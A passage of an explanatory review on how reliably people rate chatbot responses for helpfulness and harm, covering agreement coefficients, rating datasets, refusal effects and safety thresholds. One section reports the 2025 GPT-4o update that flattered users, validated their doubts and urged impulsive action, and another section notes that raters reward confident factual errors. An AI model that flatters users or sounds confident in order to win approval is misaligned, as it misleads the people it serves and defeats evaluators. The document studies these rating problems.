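A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note that the same experiment can give different results because of the particular items or raters used, as well as because of poor practice. With two raters per study, the choice of raters alone could explain a large change. The two runs of Ji and colleagues' chatbot test, each with well over 100 screened raters, matched closely.

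## How reliable ratings of helpfulness are

When two people score the same chatbot responses for helpfulness or overall quality, their agreement coefficient is often about 0.45. At that level, roughly half or less of the variation in one person's scores reflects differences between the responses. Published figures range from 0.32 to 0.996, largely because researchers choose different responses, ask different questions and discard different ratings.

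Two projects explicitly asked raters to score helpfulness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had a trained in-house team score each response on a seven-point scale. For *HelpSteer2*, an Nvidia dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 raters and had at least three score each response from 0 to 4.

Other researchers asked raters about quality more broadly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 short answers from 0 to 100. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 writing experts scored texts written by language models. For *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers rated AI data analyses on seven qualities, such as plausibility and presentation.

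Three studies asked raters narrower questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had crowd raters judge how well responses support the user's agency. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had three people mark checklist items pass or fail. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had three people score a chatbot that explains policies to students.

| Study | Question and scale | Raters per response | One rating | Average of the raters |
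|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Helpfulness, 7 points | 3 trained | Alpha 0.47 | |
| Wang and colleagues, first ratings | Helpfulness, 0–4 | 3 to 5 hired | Weighted kappa 0.465 | |
| Wang and colleagues, after filtering | Helpfulness, 0–4 | The 3 who agreed most | Weighted kappa 0.791 | |
| Li and colleagues | Answers to open-ended requests, 0–5 | 12 students | ICC 0.43 (estimate) | ICC 0.899 |
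| *An AI Co-Data-Scientist* | Seven qualities of an analysis | Several reviewers | Alpha 0.443 | ICC 0.888 |
| Tiwari | Quality, 0–100 | 9 | Correlation 0.967 | ICC 0.996 |
| *RAVEL* | Quality of writing | 2 experts | Kappa 0.71 | |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | Support for the user's agency | About 5 crowd raters | Alpha 0.320, against the others' average | |
| Ji, Lee and colleagues | Checklist items, pass or fail | 3 | Kappa 0.619 | |
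| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Correctness, 0–2 | 3 | Alpha 0.687 | |

Four of the reliability figures for a single rating lie between 0.43 and 0.47, although the raters, scales and coefficients differ. That range is the best available guess for the reliability of a single rating in a new test of ordinary chatbot responses.

Researchers often describe reliability scores in words. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health answers, uses a common set of bands for the ICC: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent. For Krippendorff's alpha, it treats anything below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

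By these rules, the reviewers' ratings of AI data analyses are excellent when measured by ICC (0.888) but unusable when measured by alpha (0.443). *An AI Co-Data-Scientist* attributes the gap to differences in how strict the reviewers are, which lower alpha but are ignored by the version of ICC it uses. Averaging also contributes to the gap. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if ten ratings each have a reliability of 0.443, their average has a reliability of 0.888, even if all ten reviewers are equally strict.

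### Easy and hard samples

Tiwari's nine annotators agreed almost perfectly. The answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and half of them were at most 77 characters long. Many questions were about facts or mathematics, so annotators could often see at once whether an answer was right.

Even so, 0.967 is a very high correlation between two people. If the true quality of the answers varied very widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points out of 100, each annotator's random error could be only about 5.5 points. Tiwari does not describe how the annotators were recruited or trained, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from easy material. A similar figure is unlikely for ratings of something like four paragraphs of advice about an elderly father's driving.

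A coefficient can fall very low when most responses deserve the same score, as the ratings from Spiliopoulou and colleagues' in-house team show. A separate, more expert team also rated 210 of the responses, with three ratings each.

| Question | All three raters agreed | Alpha | Within the experts' range | Correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 84% | 0.56 |
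| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 87% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 92% | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 92% | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 95% | 0.12 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 | 95% | 0.23 |

The raters matched far more often on conciseness than on helpfulness, but their alpha was much lower. Nearly all the responses were focused, so there were few differences between them for the raters to agree about. Spiliopoulou and colleagues call the share of ratings within the experts' range "accuracy", but this is a lenient test. If the three experts gave a response 3, 5 and 6 for helpfulness, any rating from 3 to 6 counted as accurate.

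Agreement on helpfulness was also higher because Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out requests they considered overly subjective, such as "Tell me a joke". It would probably be lower for a set of prompts that included requests for jokes, poems and personal advice.

### How filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer2

For Nvidia's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), raters scored each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. Only one person rated each response, so nobody could calculate agreement between raters.

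For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues started with three raters per response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. During the project, the researchers clarified their guidelines, for example on how to score a response to an unclear prompt. The vendor checked the work and removed people who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining ratings still differed by more than 2 points.

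| Quality | First ratings | After improvements | Final dataset | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | +0.326 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | +0.321 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | +0.259 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | +0.206 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | +0.134 |

Part of the rise was inevitable, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most. Suppose the first three people rate a response 0, 2 and 4, and two more rate it 2 and 3. The dataset keeps 2, 2 and 3, which looks like close agreement, and drops the 0 from the person who found the response useless and the 4 from the person who found it perfect. Overall, the filtering removed about half the ratings.

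The clearer guidelines probably helped too, but the published figures don't separate their effect from that of the filtering. The kappa of 0.791 covers only the ratings kept after filtering. A developer who hires one new person and gives them the final guidelines should expect agreement between 0.465 and 0.791, probably well below 0.791.

The filtering may still suit the dataset's purpose, which is to train reward models (programs that predict human ratings). A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better response in 88.8% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.1% for one built from the same base model and trained on the first HelpSteer. But HelpSteer2 also had different prompts, better responses and more raters, so this doesn't show that discarding disagreement caused the improvement.

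### PRISM and ratings made side by side

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected 68,371 replies from 21 language models, scored by 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants wrote their own prompts. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. They received no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

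In the opening turn, a participant saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that earlier numbers wouldn't influence later ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. From the second turn on, the participant rated two of that model's replies at a time.

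PRISM's scores are absolute in form, since participants gave each reply its own position on a scale. But they could compare the replies, so a score of 70 might partly mean "better than the other three". The same reply could have scored 50 alongside better replies. Kirk and colleagues report that scores differed less in later turns, when the two replies came from the same model and were similar.

A model's later scores come only from people who had already preferred it, so a mean over all turns would overstate its quality. Scores from the opening turn are a fairer basis for comparing models. The usual agreement coefficients don't apply because participants rated replies to their own prompts. The nearest substitute is the small set of repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues found within individual participants' ratings.

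Side-by-side rating is common in work on chatbots. Wang and colleagues had each person rate two responses to the same prompt, one after the other, because their early analysis suggested that this gave better-calibrated scores and discouraged careless work. For *RAVEL*, one expert scored all nine texts written to the same instruction. Raters probably agree more in such designs than they would if each saw one response alone, as absolute category rating requires.

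### Tone and factual errors

What people say they value is a poor guide to their ratings. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness before they talked to any model, and the averages were 86 to 89 out of 100. These answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a model, although Kirk and colleagues note that the design of the task may partly explain this.

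In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on what affects overall scores. One group of crowd raters marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Another group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall scores most, much more than factual errors or statements that misrepresented the user's text.

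The researchers then varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. They collected ratings of 1,500 new outputs and themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

The crowd raters missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, possibly because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowd's overall scores also had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive other raters found the response. That correlation doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more confident.

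Hosking and colleagues admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023 and were much weaker than today's, but the finding is about the readers. If anything, better models make the problem harder to spot, because their remaining errors are mixed in with more correct statements.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that had been written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a true statement false. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their answers to the other questions.

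The same effect may explain why ratings for correctness and helpfulness correlated so strongly (0.943) in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy matters more once nearly all responses are coherent, which is plausible because wrong answers seldom help anyone. But the same person gave both ratings, so someone who liked a response may also have assumed it was correct. Hosking and colleagues used different people for the error checks and the overall scores, and found a much weaker link.

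### Length and formatting

Longer responses tend to score slightly higher. In the first HelpSteer dataset, response length correlated with helpfulness at 0.195. In HelpSteer2, where the average response was three times as long, the correlation was 0.085. Tiwari found a correlation of 0.159 for very short answers. At the largest of these correlations, length accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

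These figures probably understate the effect of length for some prompts, because they pool requests that need long answers with requests that need one line. The correlation could be near zero even if raters prefer extra paragraphs in advice and dislike them in summaries.

Longer responses can also be better. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that AI judges gave longer responses higher scores, but that the link almost disappeared once they controlled for the human ratings. The human raters must therefore also have tended to prefer longer responses. Either both groups had the same bias or the longer responses were better, and we can't tell which from the ratings. Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem by instructing every model to reply in 50 words or fewer, which makes the scores easier to compare but less informative about the long answers that people often want.

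Headings, bullet points and bold type may have a similar effect, but none of these studies isolated it. A developer could measure it by having one group of raters score the driving advice as plain paragraphs and another group score the same words as a formatted list.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

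The update had introduced an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each vote was an absolute rating with two categories, cast by the person who asked the question. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery, and that user votes sometimes favour agreeable responses. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the votes, and changes to memory may have contributed.

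Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' approval, which it later called "the wrong call". A larger trial would not have caught the problem, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely.

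Hired raters may be harder to flatter than users, because the flattery is addressed to the user. If a user writes that he has already hidden his father's car keys, a response that praises his courage may please him but not a paid rater. But a rater who would have done the same may also enjoy the praise. PRISM's participants rated replies to their own prompts, so their scores resemble users' votes in this respect.

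### Answers that raters cannot check

Many people could judge whether the driving advice is kind and clear, but far fewer could tell whether it gets the rules on medical retests right. Raters who can't check a claim have to go by how it sounds, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that confident mistakes then get good ratings. They also cite an analysis of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

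Experts can notice more than crowd raters, and they may use the rating scale differently. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd raters and experts scored the same messages on 21 components of empathy. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. The crowd gave higher average scores on 18 of the 21 components, possibly because they credited the writer's apparent intentions more than the words. A developer who replaced expert raters with a crowd could therefore see scores rise even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

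Spiliopoulou and colleagues' two teams differed less, since both had training. Their average helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.56. One rating had an alpha of 0.47, so the average of three should have a reliability of about 0.73, and two interchangeable teams should correlate at about that level. The lower observed correlation suggests that the more expert team judged helpfulness somewhat differently. The comparison is rough, because 0.56 is a rank correlation and alpha measures something slightly different.

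Experts also disagree with each other. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by language models, two clinically trained experts scored responses on three factors. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for "Soothe", 0.69 for "Reframe" and 0.40 for "Endorse". The sample was small, and the 95% interval for "Endorse" runs from 0.04 to 0.64. An expert's rating is better informed than a crowd rater's, but it is still one person's opinion when the question is partly a matter of judgment.

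### Criteria, time and tools

Stated criteria raise agreement most when they give raters something to check. The three people who rated the student-policy chatbot scored groundedness (whether the retrieved policy text supported the answer) and correctness on the same three-point scale. Alpha was 0.894 for groundedness, and all three agreed on 89.7% of items. For correctness, alpha was 0.687 and all three agreed on 55.8%. When judging groundedness, the raters had the policy text to compare the answer with, which is close to having a reference.

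A checklist can have a similar effect by splitting a vague question into smaller ones. Ji, Lee and colleagues found high agreement on whether a response showed expert depth and followed a complete procedure, but low agreement on its tone and on whether its style stayed consistent. They treated these two style scores as description rather than evidence. A developer could do the same with any question on which raters disagree, though some developers may specifically want to know how people react to tone.

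More time probably helps raters find factual errors. The crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed mistakes that the researchers found by careful checking. When crowd raters and an AI judge disagreed in *HumanAgencyBench*, the researchers tended to side with the AI, and they suspected that the raters had spent too little time or lacked knowledge. But researchers differ from crowd raters in expertise, motivation and time spent, so neither study shows how much a few extra minutes would help.

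The case for giving raters search tools rests on the same reasoning, but none of these studies tested it directly. A developer could do so by planting factual errors in 50 responses and giving half the raters a search engine and five more minutes per response. If only those raters lower their scores for the responses with planted errors, the search engine and extra time are worth the added expense.

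### Grading against a professional standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, addresses the problem of unqualified raters by giving AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning a research project. It judges the results by the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models scored 65% on average.

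In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

This is still absolute rating, since the grader scores each piece of work against written requirements and needs no model answer. But the raters know the job, and the top of the scale is tied to work the organization would accept from its own people. A score of 65% is therefore more informative on its own than a 3.9 from a crowd. The conclusion is narrower, though, because it concerns one organization's tasks and standards. Each result also takes far more work to grade than a chatbot's reply.

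### What a mean helpfulness score can show

A small panel's ratings give only a rough indication of how helpful a single response is. With a reliability of 0.47, one person's ratings would put two randomly chosen responses in the same order as a very large panel of similar people about 74% of the time. The average of three people's ratings would do so about 82% of the time.

Mean ratings are more reliable for comparing two chatbots on several hundred prompts, provided that many people rate both. A clear difference then shows which chatbot similar people would rate higher after reading its answers, but not which one's advice would work better when followed.

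Adding more raters does not remove errors that the raters share. For example, if a new version of a chatbot sounds more confident but makes more factual mistakes that raters overlook, its average rating may rise, and the developer may release it even though it is less accurate.

To guard against this, the developer can have specialists check the facts in a random sample of responses from each version. The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 responses per version, a rise from 10% to 20% in the share with a serious error is only just detectable, because the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 10 percentage points. With 400 per version, the margin is about 5 points.

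## How reliable ratings of harmlessness are

People agree about harm when it is obvious. For *PluriHarms*, 100 crowd raters in the United States scored prompts from 0 to 100 for the harm that could follow if an AI assistant answered helpfully and accurately. The average score was 7 for three plainly benign prompts, such as a request for help with a résumé, and 92 for three plainly harmful ones, such as a question about which skyscrapers would be easy to destroy with a car bomb. Raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm.

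How much raters agree depends heavily on which responses they rate. In one study of eight AI models, Krippendorff's alpha for harm ratings ranged from 0.28 for two models' responses to 0.94 for another's.

### Why harm is harder to rate than sound quality

Raters have to predict whether a response will cause harm, because any harm comes later. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a user hide their elderly father's car keys. This might prevent an accident if he lives in a city with good buses, but it might keep him from reaching a doctor if he lives alone on a farm. Two raters who imagine different circumstances will give different scores, even though both have read the response correctly.

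Raters who predict the same consequences can still disagree about how harmful those consequences are. In *PluriHarms*, people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate harm higher, while men and more educated or liberal raters tended to rate it lower. Prompts about crime, self-harm or danger to children got higher ratings, and prompts about psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones.

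Harmful responses are also rare in ordinary use. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 will contain none 74% of the time. Researchers therefore write prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, so their agreement figures apply to attacks rather than everyday conversations. Even with these prompts, most responses may be harmless, which makes coefficients such as kappa unstable.

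### Policies and opinions

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) distinguishes trained raters, who follow detailed guidelines on what is unsafe, from crowd raters, who report their own view. If two trained raters disagree, one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear. If they agree, the guidelines are workable but may still be bad. Agreement between crowd raters shows how widely people share an opinion, and they can disagree even when they all rate carefully.

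In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's models and scored their own success from 0 to 4, without a fixed definition of harm. When other workers reviewed a sample of the conversations, agreement about which attacks had succeeded was low.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, gave raters safety guidelines and a five-point scale. A 1 meant a severe violation, a 2 a minor or moderate one, and a 3 a safe but unhelpful response. Both 4 and 5 meant a safe response, with 5 reserved for very helpful ones. Gwet's agreement coefficient ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches. It was lower for models that often broke the rules, so the guidelines alone don't explain the high figures. The scale also mixes safety with helpfulness, since a response rated 5 is more helpful than one rated 3 but no safer.

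In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) directly compared a policy with opinions. They took 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the main study, 123 US crowd raters answered 16 safety questions about every conversation, on subjects from dangerous content to political views and product endorsements. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and kept 104. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and five experts checked the label.

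The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed on 34% of conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%. Random carelessness is unlikely to produce such a lopsided split, so the experts, who also write guidelines for raters, evidently applied a stricter standard or noticed more.

The majority rule probably widened the gap. A conversation that 45 of the 104 raters (43%) consider unsafe still counts as safe. A lower cut-off would have matched the expert label on some of these conversations, but it might also have flagged others that the expert considered safe.

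### How large the disagreements are

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 harm ratings of responses from eight models that accept text and images. Professional attackers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images. Seventeen annotators rated the first four models, and 12 rated their successors. They used a five-point scale based on consequences: none (1), minor (2), noticeable but manageable (3), significant and long-lasting (4), and severe or possibly irreversible (5).

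When annotators disagreed, their ratings were usually one step apart, most often 1 and 2. They were almost never 1 and 5. One-step disagreements have little effect on an average, but they can change the result of a comparison when the cut-off falls between the two ratings.

| Model | Ratings of 2 or more | Ratings of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6% | 12.7% |

Ford and colleagues count any harm as a successful attack, and by that measure GPT-5 was less safe than its predecessor. If only moderate or worse harm counts, GPT-5 was safer. The results differ because GPT-5 received many ratings of 2, at the boundary where annotators disagreed most. The two panels of annotators also appear to have had no members in common, and they rated responses from different models, so a stricter second panel could explain part of any change. A Rasch correction could not rule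 this out unless both panels had rated some of the same responses.

Crowd raters disagree even about short statements. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 AI models write roughly 650,000 stories and looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, such as being a woman and having an administrative job. They found 1,580 such associations. In the United Kingdom, 247 people rated their agreement that these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each association received about eight ratings. One appendix describes the scale as running from "not acceptable" to "fully acceptable", but the instructions that participants saw use the agreement scale.

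Ratings of the same association had an average standard deviation of 1.00. With eight raters, the 95% margin of error on an average rating is about 0.8 points, so the result for any single association is uncertain. For example, the association between living in a city and having no children ranked fifth most harmful, with an average of 4.29, above the association between unemployment and homelessness, at 4.14. A larger panel could easily reverse that order.

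The same 23 models also rated the associations, and the standard deviation among them averaged only 0.61. Compared with the human panel, models from different companies tended to underrate harm in the same areas, including age, religion and income, and to overrate it for gender. Shared errors like these increase agreement, so the models' closer agreement doesn't make them better judges. The models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.64, and random error in the small human panels probably lowered that figure.

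### How refusals inflate agreement

If a chatbot replies only that it can't help, nearly everyone will rate the reply "not at all harmful". Suppose two raters score 100 responses, 60 of which are refusals like this. They agree on every refusal and on 24 of the other 40 responses. Their overall agreement is 84%, but it is only 60% on the responses that aren't refusals. Making the chatbot refuse more often would raise overall agreement even if the raters got no better.

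How refusals affect an agreement coefficient depends on the other responses. In Ford and colleagues' study, annotators marked refusals separately, so readers can compare the refusal rate with the agreement figures.

| Model | Ratings marked as refusals | Exact agreement | Alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
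| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

The three models with the most refusals have the three highest alphas, but among the other models alpha does not consistently rise with refusals. The two Pixtral models hardly ever refused, but their responses ranged from harmless to extremely harmful, which gave annotators large differences to agree on. Responses from the Claude models and GPT-5 were nearly all rated 1 or 2, and such a skewed distribution lowers alpha and raises AC2.

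The exact-agreement figures suggest that the calculations treated refusal as a separate category. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, 89% of ratings were "not at all harmful" when refusals are included, so two ratings drawn at random would match about 80% of the time, but the reported exact agreement is only 64%. If the alpha calculation also treated refusals separately, some of GPT-4o's alpha of 0.94 reflects agreement about whether the model had refused, which is much easier to judge than how harmful a response is.

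Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but by their own counts GPT-4o refused far more often. They are right that refusal needs its own measure, because a chatbot that refuses every question could appear perfectly safe and perfectly easy to rate. A developer should have raters mark refusals separately, and should report agreement on harm both with and without them.

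### Whether higher scores mean more severe harm

Mishra and colleagues devised two measures to test whether each step up a harm scale means worse harm, which agreement coefficients don't show. They applied the measures to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Crowd raters scored each prompt-image pair from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), and trained raters labeled it safe or unsafe.

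Nobody can observe true severity, so the trained raters' verdicts served as the standard. The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether items with higher scores are more likely to be unsafe by that standard. The second, weighted recall area, is the chance that the rater gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

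Here are two imaginary raters who scored the same ten items, five safe and five unsafe:

| Score | Rater A: safe / unsafe items | Rater A: unsafe share | Rater B: safe / unsafe items | Rater B: unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 | 4 / 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 0 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 / 2 | 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 / 2 | 1 | 0 / 2 | 1 |

The second measure is simpler to calculate. Five safe and five unsafe items make 25 pairs. Rater A scores the unsafe item higher in 24 of them and gives both items a 2 in the remaining pair. Rater B also scores the unsafe item higher in 24 pairs, but in the remaining pair gives the unsafe item a 1 and the safe item a 2. Both raters therefore get 24/25, or 0.96.

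For the first measure, the analyst works up the scale:

1. At each score, take the unsafe share. For every lower score, subtract the highest unsafe share reached up to that point, and add up the differences.
2. Add the totals for all the scores.
3. Divide by 6, the largest possible total on a five-point scale. If the result is negative, replace it with 0.

Rater A's unsafe share at score 3 is 1. The highest shares reached by scores 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the total is (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) + (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. Rater B is penalized at score 2, with a total of (0 − 0) + (0 − 1) = −1, because a 2 from this rater indicates less danger than a 1.

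| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Sum | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rater B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

Mishra and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low. Rater A gets 0.98 and Rater B gets 0.49. A developer could rely on either rater to tell safe from unsafe, but only Rater A's lower scores are in a sensible order.

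The first measure is also higher for raters who use the whole scale. A rater who gave every safe item a 0 and every unsafe item a 4 would make no mistakes but score only 0.17. A low value may therefore mean that a rater avoids the middle of the scale, and the analyst has to check the individual scores. In small samples, one item can also change the value a lot, as it does for Rater B.

Because the standard is yes-or-no, the measures also detect differences in severity only to the extent that worse items are more likely to get an unsafe verdict. If trained raters always call both a crude insult and bomb-making instructions unsafe, the measures can't show whether a crowd rater recognizes that the instructions are worse.

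Mishra and colleagues divided the crowd into groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and used each group's most common score for each item. The groups separated safe from unsafe images about equally well, but Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values on the first measure. On sexual images, for example, White raters got 0.45 on the first measure and 0.64 on the second, while Latinx raters got 0.34 and 0.62. Compared with the White group, a higher score from the Latinx group was a weaker sign that the trained raters would call an image unsafe.

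That doesn't mean Latinx raters are worse judges of harm in general, because for violent images they had the second-highest value of the five ethnic groups on the first measure.

### How the standard changes the result

Mishra and colleagues repeated the analysis, using the other crowd raters' judgments as the standard for each group's scores. Black groups had the lowest values on both measures, although they had not stood out when the standard was trained raters' judgments.

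The scores had not changed. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may overlook what historically marginalized people consider harmful, while the trained raters' guidelines may account for it. This is plausible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it.

A developer who used these measures to drop the "least responsive" groups would therefore remove different people depending on the standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against excluding groups this way and recommend selecting the most responsive raters within every group. This keeps the panel nominally diverse but favours members of each group who already agree with the standard.

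Another analysis covered ratings of 107,620 online comments, with other crowd raters as the standard. Groups of raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, possibly because they knew the slang. Groups for whom religion was important scored lower on the first measure. A low score can therefore reflect unfamiliar language or different values, as well as poor use of the scale.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

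A developer can reduce disagreement among raters by writing a policy, training raters to apply it and clarifying it wherever they differ. Le Jeune and colleagues reduced disagreement by choosing a fairly uniform panel. They argue that people from cultures with opposing views of a stereotype would give polarized ratings, which would weaken the signal. A panel from one country gives every model the same point of comparison.

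This approach produces labels that other raters can reproduce at a modest cost, but it loses information about who objects and why. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge that their panel, which was 90% White, may have missed stereotypes that matter elsewhere, so they treat their count of harmful associations as a minimum. Although the panel members were all from one country, they still disagreed by about a point on a typical association.

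Aroyo et al. and *PluriHarms* treat disagreement between raters as information. Both collect about 100 ratings per item and publish the individual ratings with details about the raters, so developers can see when an average hides disagreement among them.

*PluriHarms* provides good evidence that some of the disagreement is systematic. When GPT-5 was given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 points when it was given the panel's average ratings instead. If disagreement were pure noise, a person's own ratings would give no advantage. Some of the gain may come from learning how strict a person is, which is weak evidence of their values.

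People's backgrounds explain little of the disagreement. Ten demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts accounted for 27%. In the image data, Black raters agreed with each other slightly more than with everyone else (0.26 versus 0.23), and East Asian raters agreed with each other no more than with others. The full distribution of ratings is therefore more informative than an average for each demographic group, which would hide most of the disagreement.

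Group results can still reveal a problem that the overall distribution hides, such as a joke that offends mainly the people it is about, but they need larger panels than researchers usually have. Aroyo and colleagues kept 13 multiracial raters. If about half of them call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is roughly 27 percentage points. Which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement coefficient, while White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer.

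Treating disagreement as information also has drawbacks. It requires many more raters and doesn't produce a single label for training or testing a model. It can also preserve careless ratings as if they were real opinions. Aroyo and colleagues concede that researchers need better ways to tell sincere differences from mistakes, and the swings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in individual raters' *PluriHarms* scores point to the same problem.

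Screening raters doesn't settle whether their ratings are reliable, because the checks also involve judgments about harm. *Whose View of Safety?* flagged raters for manual review if they chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. Someone who does that may be clicking through the task or hard to offend.

### When a decision needs one threshold

A chatbot either sends a response or withholds it, so a developer eventually has to turn the ratings into a yes or no. The developer can still collect the full distribution of ratings first, then set the threshold as a share of raters, for example by withholding any response that 20% of the panel considers seriously harmful. Choosing that percentage means deciding whose objections count. Using an average rating also involves such a decision, but less visibly.

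For severe physical harm, a policy is a better basis than the majority's rating for deciding whether to withhold a response. Suppose 19 of 20 raters find advice about heart medicine harmless, but the other, a pharmacist, recognizes the dose as lethal. The developer should check the dose and, if the pharmacist is right, withhold the response.

People's opinions deserve more weight when the harm is mainly offence or unfair treatment, because their reactions are part of the harm. A developer may still need one rule for crude jokes, but it should also report what share of people disagree with the rule and any clear differences between groups. For ratings near the cut-off, the developer should report how the results change when the cut-off moves by one step, because that move reverses the order of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

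### Raters' welfare

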